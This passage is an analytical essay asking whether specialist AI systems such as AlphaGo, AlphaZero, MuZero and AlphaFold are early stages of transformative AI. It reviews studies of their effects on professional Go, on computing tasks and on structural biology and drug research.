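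Continuity can mislead when the design test fails. The Gradient's essay repeats a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened some claims of progress in AI to treating the first monkey to climb a tree as a step towards landing on the moon. Each taller tree brings the monkey closer to the moon, but climbing trees doesn't lead to the design of a rocket.

The continuity test checks whether a specialist system is a small instance of the larger change, and the other two check whether it is a cause of that change. AlphaGo could fail the continuity test, because winning at Go isn't a small amount of curing disease or writing software, and still pass the other two. Under these tests, the larger change might also have no early phase. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden technical advance could have radical effects without a smaller transformation beforehand as a warning.

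### Bound to happen by 1810?

The third meaning of "early" is the hardest to test. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote on delayed effects that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", even though most of it was still to come. He thinks there is a decent chance that developments in the next few decades will more or less guarantee that AI has an impact of that size.

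Muehlhauser uses "lock-in" for a change that is guaranteed but has mostly not happened yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead use it for an existing change that is hard to reverse because the technology has become so widespread, as with the QWERTY keyboard.

If he is right about 1810, measured effects are a poor guide to what is coming, because steam was then adding about 0.02% a year to output per worker. Some independent evidence supports a turning point around that date. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

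A turning point doesn't guarantee a larger change, though, because growth that has sped up can slow down again. The Gradient's essay argues that economic transformations are not inevitable, because many things have to come together at once, and it cites historians who credit Britain's coal and convenient geography as well as its technology. Muehlhauser writes only that the impact "may have been" guaranteed, and the footnote gives no argument for the date.

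It is even harder to show that a single machine was the point of no return. For Newcomen's engine to qualify, the industrial revolution would have to have been avoidable before 1712 and inevitable afterwards. Muehlhauser's date is almost a century later, so it does not support this. Someone who made the same claim for AlphaGo would have to show that transformative AI was avoidable before March 2016 and inevitable afterwards, whatever governments and investors did, and impressive results at Go are not evidence for either.

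### The problem of hindsight

All three meanings of "early" refer to something later. The philosopher Arthur Danto illustrated the problem this creates by imagining a chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens. *What did Danto show?* (2026) explains that this chronicler could record the events in Prague that set off the war in 1618, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew it would last thirty years. Biology has the same problem. When an animal population splits in two, it becomes clear only many generations later whether the split has produced a new species.

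"AlphaGo began the transformation of society by AI" is a sentence of this kind. Someone who knew all of AlphaGo's code, and everything anyone did with it in 2016, could not have confirmed the sentence from that alone.

Hindsight makes the start of a larger change look more obvious than it was. By 1600, miners in central Europe had water-powered machinery that could drain mines 700 or 800 feet deep. In 1712, Newcomen's steam engine was another way of doing the same job, and the water-powered machinery had been doing it for more than a century. People remember Newcomen's engine as the start of an age because of what engineers later made from it. Presumably, many more specialised machines were replaced by something better without leading to anything larger, and people don't write about those as early phases of a change.

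*What did Danto show?* argues that the problem has little practical importance, since everybody already knows that some explanations have to wait. That seems right here too, because people can now check much of the claim about AlphaGo, including whether later developers used its methods. They have to wait only to judge whether the larger change arrived.

### Dating the start by a share of tasks

Another approach is to choose a threshold in advance, as Tom Davidson did in a 2023 model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy. In it, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in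 place of everyone doing those tasks.

Davidson then estimates how long it takes to get from 20% to 100%. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the training algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His median estimate for the time between the two milestones is about three years.

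He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary, but he rejects 5% because "a few one-off wins", such as automated driving, could be enough to reach it. That concern is relevant to specialist systems, and British steam power illustrates it. Steam supplied about 6% of the country's horsepower in 1760, when it did little but pump water, so a 5% rule would have dated the start of the age of steam to 1760 or earlier. A 20% rule would have dated it to about 1800, which looks more sensible but leaves out the whole period in which Newcomen's engine was the best available.

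Today's specialist systems are far below both thresholds. In 2023, Davidson used estimates of the size of the AI market to put all AI together below 1% of cognitive tasks. Automating 1% would be worth around $0.5 trillion a year, since about half of the world's output, then roughly $100 trillion a year, went to labour. General-purpose models have surely raised AI's share since, but specialist systems contribute very little to it. The occupations closest to AlphaFold and the weather models earn only about 0.07% of US wages, so it would take about 300 groups of that size to reach 20%.

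Part of the reason is that the measure gives almost no weight to a task that hardly anyone did in 2020, however useful it has since become. Nobody in 2020 was paying people to work out anywhere near as many protein structures as AlphaFold has since predicted. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones.

Davidson's threshold works reasonably well for finding small instances of automation, but it would miss systems that contribute to automation indirectly. If developers learned something from AlphaGo that helped them train general-purpose models more efficiently, his model would count that as an improvement in algorithms. The improvement would bring the 20% mark closer, even though AlphaGo itself had not automated any paid tasks.

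## What have game-playing systems changed?

Go programs have changed how professionals play, and engineers have applied the same methods to a few computing tasks that they could turn into games. Both effects come from how these programs choose a move.

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that this makes a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions. A program therefore has to judge which moves are worth examining and how good a position is without playing out the game.

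AlphaGo used one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind trained the first to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. On its own, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. A copy then learned from more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, which raised its win rate against Pachi to 85%. The second network learned to predict the winner from a single position, using another 30 million games that the improved copy played against itself.

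Neither network was superhuman without search. The imitation network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a strong human would play AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search found that the move led to good positions.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaZero uses a single network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search runs many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average for every move that led there.

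The important part is how a simulation decides which move to follow. Silver and colleagues describe the rule in words: prefer moves with a high average value, a high probability and few visits so far. In its standard form, the rule is to follow the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have included it, and N is the number that have included any move from this position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high network probability and few simulations so far.

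Suppose that there are three legal moves, that c is 1, and that the search has run 100 simulations, so √N is 10:

| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Visits n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.64 | 79 | 0.64 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.30 × 10 ÷ 20 = 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.06 × 10 ÷ 3 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation follows B, even though A has the better average, because the search has visited B much less. If B now leads to a position that the network evaluates at −0.25, B's average drops to 0.13 and its score to about 0.27, so the simulation after that goes back to A. If B had led to a good position instead, its average would have risen and the search would have kept exploring it.

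In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most often. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so it relied on selecting the right ones. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging its evaluations of those positions also helps, because errors tend to cancel out. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides, so one badly misjudged position can determine their choice of move.

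### How self-play retrains the network

AlphaZero's network starts out random, so it plays its first games badly. But search makes even a poor network play a little better, because some simulations reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. The network can then learn from the search.

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. Suppose that A ends up with 600 visits, B with 180 and C with 20. As shares, these are 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, while the network's own probabilities were 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06. The training program adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's shares. It also adjusts the value towards the actual result of the game. The error it reduces is

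(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is a move's share of the visits, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The sum runs over all the moves.

The retrained network makes better guesses, which help the next search produce better training targets. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

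### What human input remained

Each successor to AlphaGo needed less from people:

| System | Human games | Rules of the game | Played |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | no | yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | no | no | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo Zero had already stopped using human games, but its training still exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry, which chess lacks, and its settings were nearly identical for all three games. It still needed the rules, because its search has to compute the position that follows each move.

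MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second predicts how a move will change the list and how many points it will earn. The third uses the list to estimate the probability of choosing each move and how well the game is likely to go. The list doesn't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best system on 42 of the 57 Atari games.

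MuZero learned without being given the rules, but people still had to supply a working copy of each game for it to practise on, one that responded to its moves and reported the score.

### Professional players improved

It is hard to measure whether Go professionals have improved as a group, because they win half their games against each other however well they play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead measured the quality of individual moves using KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any person. They took 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move it rated best. The researchers rated a professional's decision as better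 when the gap between these estimates was smaller.

Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. The average move improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. That is a small gain for one move, but it can add up because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

Shin and colleagues also recorded the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in the records. This move normally comes later as the records grow, but after 2016–17 it came earlier. These moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than the others. They improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as the others, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1.

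Several tests suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the 60% that did not. It rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before. It also rose for moves made just after the opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

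The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a Go program, so it can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a coincidence seems unlikely after 66 flat years. The timing also suggests that the programs themselves, rather than excitement over AlphaGo, were the cause. In an essay, Henrik Karlsson notes that an earlier paper by Shin and two colleagues dated the shift to about 18 months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. That was when Leela Zero appeared, a free program that let players see which moves the AI was evaluating and why.

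### Professional openings became more alike

Go players begin many games with standard corner sequences called joseki, which they have refined over centuries. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked these sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, counting the first eight moves in a corner as one pattern. The pattern that became the most common had almost never appeared before the first public release of a strong program in February 2017. Its share then rose to 18.7%.

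The four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13% of the total for about 15 years, then jumped to as much as 37%. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

This is consistent with the finding that play became more novel, because Shin and colleagues compare each game with past games, while Choi and colleagues compare players with their contemporaries. Professionals abandoned the old openings and then largely settled on the same new ones. A game can also combine common corner patterns into a whole-board position that has never occurred before.

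The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns accounted for 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that this is because a program gives a move's winning chance without the reason for it, so a player needs considerable skill to know what to do next. Lee Sedol goes further, saying that AI has widened the gap in ability because the best players make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun, *Lee Sedol, Ten Years after the AlphaGo Match*, 2026). Choi and colleagues' data fit this view but do not establish it, since they measure who adopted the new openings, not who won more games as a result.

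According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professional Go players now train with programs such as KataGo every day, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because professionals agreed with KataGo about 40% of the time in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, although the two counts may cover different parts of the game.

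People have not caught up with the programs. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo under conditions that strongly favoured him. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop computing during his turns (Yangcheng Evening News, *South Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo*, 2026). He lost the first game badly. In the second, he started two stones ahead, an advantage worth about 17 points, and won by 4.5 points. He then won the deciding game (Kwon, *Shin's Move Surpasses AI*, 2026).

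Not everyone considers the change an improvement. Lee Sedol had thought of Go as an art that expressed a player's personality. In a New York Times interview, republished by The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. Neither study of professional games measures this kind of loss.

### Matrices, sorting and video

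DeepMind has also used these methods on problems in computing. Dean puts the gains at about 4% for two uses of MuZero, in video compression and in allocating memory on chips. She puts the gains between 5 and 30% for systems that DeepMind specialised for one problem, including AlphaTensor and AlphaDev.

AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including whenever they run a neural network. The usual method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 grids, and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor treats the search as a game in which each move adds one multiplication to the procedure, and reaching a correct procedure in fewer moves earns a better score. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2022 that AlphaTensor had found a procedure with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaTensor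 also found procedures for ordinary numbers that ran 10 to 20% faster than common methods on particular chips.

The record for ordinary numbers remained at 49 until 2025, when another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a procedure with 48. Hassabis likens AlphaEvolve's search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for moves, but Dean doesn't think AlphaEvolve's ideas came from AlphaGo. If she is right, that advance isn't an effect of game-playing systems.

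AlphaDev writes short sorting routines, one processor instruction at a time, and scores them on whether they sort correctly and how fast they run. DeepMind announced in 2023 that AlphaDev's routines were up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines, which now run inside a great deal of ordinary software.

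When compressing video, MuZero decides how much data to use for each frame. Using too much early leaves too little for later scenes, so the choices depend on each other like moves in a game. There is no opponent, so DeepMind compared each attempt with MuZero's earlier attempts at the same video and counted a better result as a win. By 2022, DeepMind was using MuZero on part of YouTube's traffic. A 4% reduction in data is worth a lot of money at that scale, but viewers would not notice it.

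### Why so few problems fit

All three tasks have exact rules and a clear score, and simulating them takes little compute. A computer can quickly check whether a matrix procedure is correct, run a sorting routine millions of times, or compress the same clip again with different settings and measure the size and quality of the result.

Fast simulation matters because these systems need so much training. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. If each game had been a laboratory experiment that took a day, running them one at a time would have taken about 120,000 years.

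MuZero reduced the need for exact rules but did not remove it. At Go, its learned predictions remained useful in searches about 100 times longer than those it had trained with, and it played as well as a system that had the real rules. On the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its predictions were less accurate for these games. Looking ahead helps less when predictions are inaccurate, and predictions about a hospital or an economy would be much less accurate than predictions about a video game. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), that "the real world's a lot harder than a game".

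### Is Go narrowly transformed?

The change in Go is practically irreversible, which clearly meets half of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard for narrowly transformative AI. Professionals have reorganised their training around the programs, and a player who gave them up would face opponents who still used them. Even if every player preferred the old game, as Lee Sedol seems to, no one could return to it alone. Competition kept nuclear weapons in place in a similar way.

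The difficulty is that professional Go is such a small domain. Choi and colleagues' records cover only 1,714 professional players over 19 years, far fewer people than a sector like education involves. If professional Go counts as a sector, so does almost any specialised activity, and plenty of ordinary software would qualify as narrowly transformative. It seems more sensible to say that Go changed in the right way but on much too small a scale.

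The direct uses, in video compression and sorting, reach far more people than professional Go does, but the improvements are small and easy to undo. An engineer could put the old sorting routine back in an afternoon, and most programs would run almost as fast as they do now.

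## What has protein-structure prediction changed?

AlphaFold has changed how biologists determine protein structures and which proteins they study. Nobody has yet measured an effect on medicine.

### Why shapes are hard to predict

Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, in an order set by DNA, so biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from its gene. The protein's shape is much harder to find. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein and combine images of them from different angles. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of one structure at around $100,000 or more. Researchers have determined structures experimentally for fewer than 0.1% of known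 proteins.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives two reasons why computing a protein's shape is difficult. A chain of 100 amino acids can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes, so no computer can try them all. Even when the right shape was among the candidates, no formula was accurate enough to tell it from wrong shapes that looked almost as plausible.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

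AlphaFold 2 gets most of its information from evolution. Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and the differences contain clues to its shape. Here is an invented example with three positions along the chain:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | positive charge | negative charge | small |
| Mouse | positive charge | negative charge | large |
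| Chicken | negative charge | positive charge | small |
| Frog | negative charge | positive charge | large |
| Zebrafish | positive charge | negative charge | small |

Positions 12 and 47 always have opposite charges. They probably touch in the folded protein, because opposite charges attract, and a change at one position would break the contact unless the other changed too. Position 80 varies independently of them, so there is no such evidence about where it sits.

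Real cases are messier, because two positions can also vary together when both touch a third, or when several of the species inherited both changes from a common ancestor. AlphaFold's network learned to allow for this by training on proteins with known structures. It works on two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two might lie relative to each other. The network updates both tables using attention, a calculation that determines how much each entry should depend on each of the others. Information passes between the tables in both directions through 48 rounds of processing.

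The network also uses geometry. If position 12 is close to 47, and 47 is close to 80, then 12 can't be far from 80. So the network updates its estimate for each pair of positions using the triangles the pair forms with every other position.

A final module turns these estimates into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, then works out the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone. AlphaFold feeds the result back into the network and repeats the calculation, normally three times.

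AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. During training, it learned to estimate how closely its predictions would match the experimental structures. Researchers generally treat a score of 70 or more as good enough to use. Scores tend to be low for proteins with few known relatives and for stretches of protein with no fixed shape. About 36% of the predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, compared with 73% for the bacterium *E. coli* (Kahn, 2025, *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app*).

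DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 experimental structures, and then on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. The system therefore depends on decades of laboratory work.

### The 2020 contest and the newer versions

The contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 has run every two years since 1994. Its main score, out of 100, measures how much of a predicted structure lies close enough to the experimental one. Through 2016, the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the assessors considered as accurate as an experiment. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the results, predicted that AlphaFold 2 would change "everything", including medicine, research and bioengineering.

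AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a single protein chain, usually in its default state. The later AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how several chains fit together. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, adds DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which makes it more relevant to medicine because most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-design sister company, reported in February 2026 that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

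### Laboratories kept experimenting

Hill and Stein found that laboratories submitted experimental structures at nearly the same rate after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large batch of AlphaFold predictions, even though a prediction is free and an experiment can cost $100,000. They studied 61,638 structures submitted between 2017 and early 2024 to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. More than 60% of the submissions near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't move much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since its average confidence score for the proteins they worked on fell by only one point.

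Structural biologists have good reasons to keep determining structures experimentally. Terwilliger and colleagues, cited by Hill and Stein, estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position. Biologists also often need to know what shape a protein takes when a drug or another protein is attached to it, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* still publish experimental structures at about the same rate as before, which suggests that other scientists find them useful and that structural biologists aren't just carrying on with the work they trained for.

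Protein-structure prediction has changed how crystallographers do their experiments. X-ray data lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, and crystallographers usually make up for this by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, slightly under half of X-ray structures of proteins without a close solved relative relied on this shortcut. The share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards, because a prediction can also serve as the starting point. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the reported starting points for these proteins.

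### Research shifted towards unsolved proteins

A study of fertilisation shows how a predicted structure can lead to a biological discovery. Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had linked to reproduction. The team used the prediction to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, then ran experiments that supported the idea. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that such a laboratory would previously have had to wait for someone else to solve the structure.

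To find out whether this happened more widely, Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from a curated database. AlphaFold's predictions gave biologists new information about 92% of them, but added little for the other 8% or so, which already had experimental structures when the predictions came out. If the predictions matter, research on the proteins without experimental structures should have grown relative to research on the rest.

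Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures. They compared growth rates, because a solved protein had roughly nine times as many papers to begin with. The two groups followed similar trends before the release. Their estimates imply these changes afterwards:

| How papers are counted | Solved proteins: papers after, as a share of before | Unsolved proteins: the same | Relative rise for unsolved proteins |
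|---|---|---|---|
| Once for every protein covered | 61.3% | 71.2% | 16% |
| Split equally among the proteins covered | 60.8% | 74.4% | 22% |
| Only papers about a single protein | 61.8% | 77.3% | 25% |

The counts fell in both groups, probably because the database's curators read each paper before adding it and had not caught up with recent years. But they fell less for unsolved proteins, and the gap grew over time, to between 35 and 40% by 2024. Hill and Stein summarise the results as a relative increase of 15 to 40%.

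The shift is moderate in absolute terms. The unsolved group's share of the research rose from about 44% before AlphaFold to about 49% after it, with each paper split among its proteins. These figures come from a rough calculation based on Hill and Stein's averages.

If the curators caught up faster on obscure proteins, that would explain some of the rise. But by 2024, papers about previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved proteins did, which supports AlphaFold as a cause. Only about 2% of all the papers cited AlphaFold, though many scientists who use it probably don't cite it.

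### No detectable rise in early drug research

An early step in finding a drug is to test which small molecules attach to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein counted the published results of such tests. After AlphaFold, the number of results for proteins with unsolved structures rose by 2% relative to those with solved structures, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

That estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so there could have been an increase as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep many of their results private. The lack of a detectable rise therefore doesn't show that AlphaFold has had no effect at this stage.

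Hill and Stein favour the explanation that researchers need to know what a protein does in a disease before they look for a drug against it. Researchers first established that HIV needs an enzyme called protease to replicate. They then solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, and the first drug to block it won approval in 1995. AlphaFold can provide the structure but not the knowledge of the disease. Hill argues that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any one step would do little to speed it up. Hill and Stein doubt another possible explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that make good drug targets, because a US research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

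### Why adopters can submit more while the total stays flat

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the policy research group Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate than a baseline of other structural biologists. This seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat.

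Suppose 100 laboratories each submit ten structures a year and 20 of them adopt AlphaFold. If adoption raised their output by 47% and nothing else changed, the total would go from 1,000 to 1,094. For the total to stay at 1,000, the other 80 would have to submit about 12% fewer structures. The laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may also have been more productive anyway, in which case it didn't cause the difference.

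Some evidence supports this last explanation. Hill and Stein cite Yu's finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers by their earlier records, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the kind of people who choose it. They also identify adopters by citations, which show that a researcher has come across AlphaFold but not how much they use it. The 45 to 49% figure is therefore best read as a description of adopters, and the effect of adoption could be much smaller.

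The study found that papers and researchers building on AlphaFold 2 were 23 to 34% more likely than the baseline to be cited in a patent, but the figures for other frontier methods in structural biology were similar. By this measure, AlphaFold has been about as useful to inventors as other leading methods of its time. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

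AlphaFold may also have helped less prestigious universities. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) divided 500 universities into four groups that had each produced a quarter of the papers in top journals. In structural biology, the lowest-ranked group's share rose from about 24% to 30% by 2023, with no similar rise outside protein research. The timing weakens the case that AlphaFold caused this, because most of the rise came in the two years after the first AlphaFold in 2018, which was not accurate enough to replace experiments and had no public database of predictions. The evidence is better for other protein research, where the group's share rose from 26% to 30% after AlphaFold 2.

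### Are experiments exploring new territory?

AlphaFold could encourage laboratories to try unfamiliar proteins, because a prediction makes a difficult experiment less risky. It could also draw them towards familiar proteins, which they can study in detail using a good prediction. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 experimental structures. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had worked on a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Papers citing AlphaFold, which accounted for 20.5% of the new structures in 2024, covered 38.3% more novel proteins than other papers, but their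 structures fitted the experimental data less well. This difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures based on data of equal quality, so AlphaFold's users seem to have taken on harder cases.

Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with each other instead. For 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with a confidence score of at least 70, and checked whether experiments on the well-predicted proteins grew faster after the release. These are their estimates for a protein that AlphaFold covers completely, relative to one that it does not cover at all:

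| Type of experimental structure | Change after AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already solved before 2017 | +64% |
| Structures showing a new shape of a protein | +41% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| Structures with a new kind of fold | −62% |

Mohnen and Gans found no increase in structures of previously unsolved proteins. They estimate a 31% fall, but warn that part of this decline began before AlphaFold. They conclude that laboratories are learning more about familiar proteins while doing less to explore unfamiliar ones. This could also affect future AI systems, which will be trained on the structures laboratories produce now.

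Neither comparison is conclusive. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, so other changes around 2021, such as laboratories resuming normal work after the pandemic, could explain part of their result. Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem by comparing proteins in the same years, but their method cannot detect an effect that AlphaFold had on all proteins equally, as it might have if it made biologists more adventurous in general. Their 41% increase doesn't contradict the flat total because it is a difference between two kinds of protein. Few real proteins are at either extreme, and the difference in total structures between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins is about 14%.

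Sun and colleagues find that the decline in novelty stopped mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, while Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures for those proteins. They define novelty differently, which may partly explain the disagreement.

The evidence is more consistent for biologists who use structures without determining them. Sun and colleagues found that by 2025, the share of these biologists' papers on genes that lacked an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. That agrees with Hill and Stein's result, although the two teams used different databases. AlphaFold has probably widened the range of proteins that biologists study, even if not the range whose structures they determine by experiment.

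### Drugs as of late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation and machine learning, so it should not be credited to AlphaFold. There is also no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered".

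Isomorphic Labs is a much better test of structure prediction. Hassabis founded it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and it has partnered with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November. It reported positive laboratory results for its cancer and immunology programmes, but its first drugs were still on their way to clinical trials. The drugs also depend on newer systems than AlphaFold 2. John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold 2, told Kahn that its successors would probably play a more direct part in drug discovery.

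AlphaFold 2 may help sooner with existing drugs. Kahn reports that scientists used it to identify two approved drugs that might treat Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that kills more than 10,000 people a year. Repurposing an approved drug avoids some early safety work, but a promising candidate is still far from an effective treatment.

The lack of an approved drug is weak evidence about AlphaFold's eventual importance. Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, and the predictions have been public for just over five. Most candidates also fail. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% the second, and 25 to 30% the third. Multiplying these gives a 6 to 7% chance of passing all three. Unless AI-designed drugs do much better than average, Isomorphic Labs will need quite a few candidates to have a good chance of one success.

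### Has AlphaFold narrowly transformed biology?

Of the three areas that Lupas named in 2020, only research has clear evidence of change. In medicine, nobody has detected an increase even in early drug testing, and these studies did not measure bioengineering separately. Lupas's prediction that "everything" would change could still come true, but the measured effects so far are much smaller.

AlphaFold would meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard for narrowly transformative AI if biologists could not, in practice, go back to working without it. Without it, crystallographers working on unfamiliar proteins would lose their most common starting point, and many projects like Pauli's would stall. Her team uses AlphaFold 2 "for every project". But laboratories never stopped determining structures by experiment, so they would still have the skills and equipment to do so. In 2024, almost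 four-fifths of new structures came from papers that did not cite AlphaFold.

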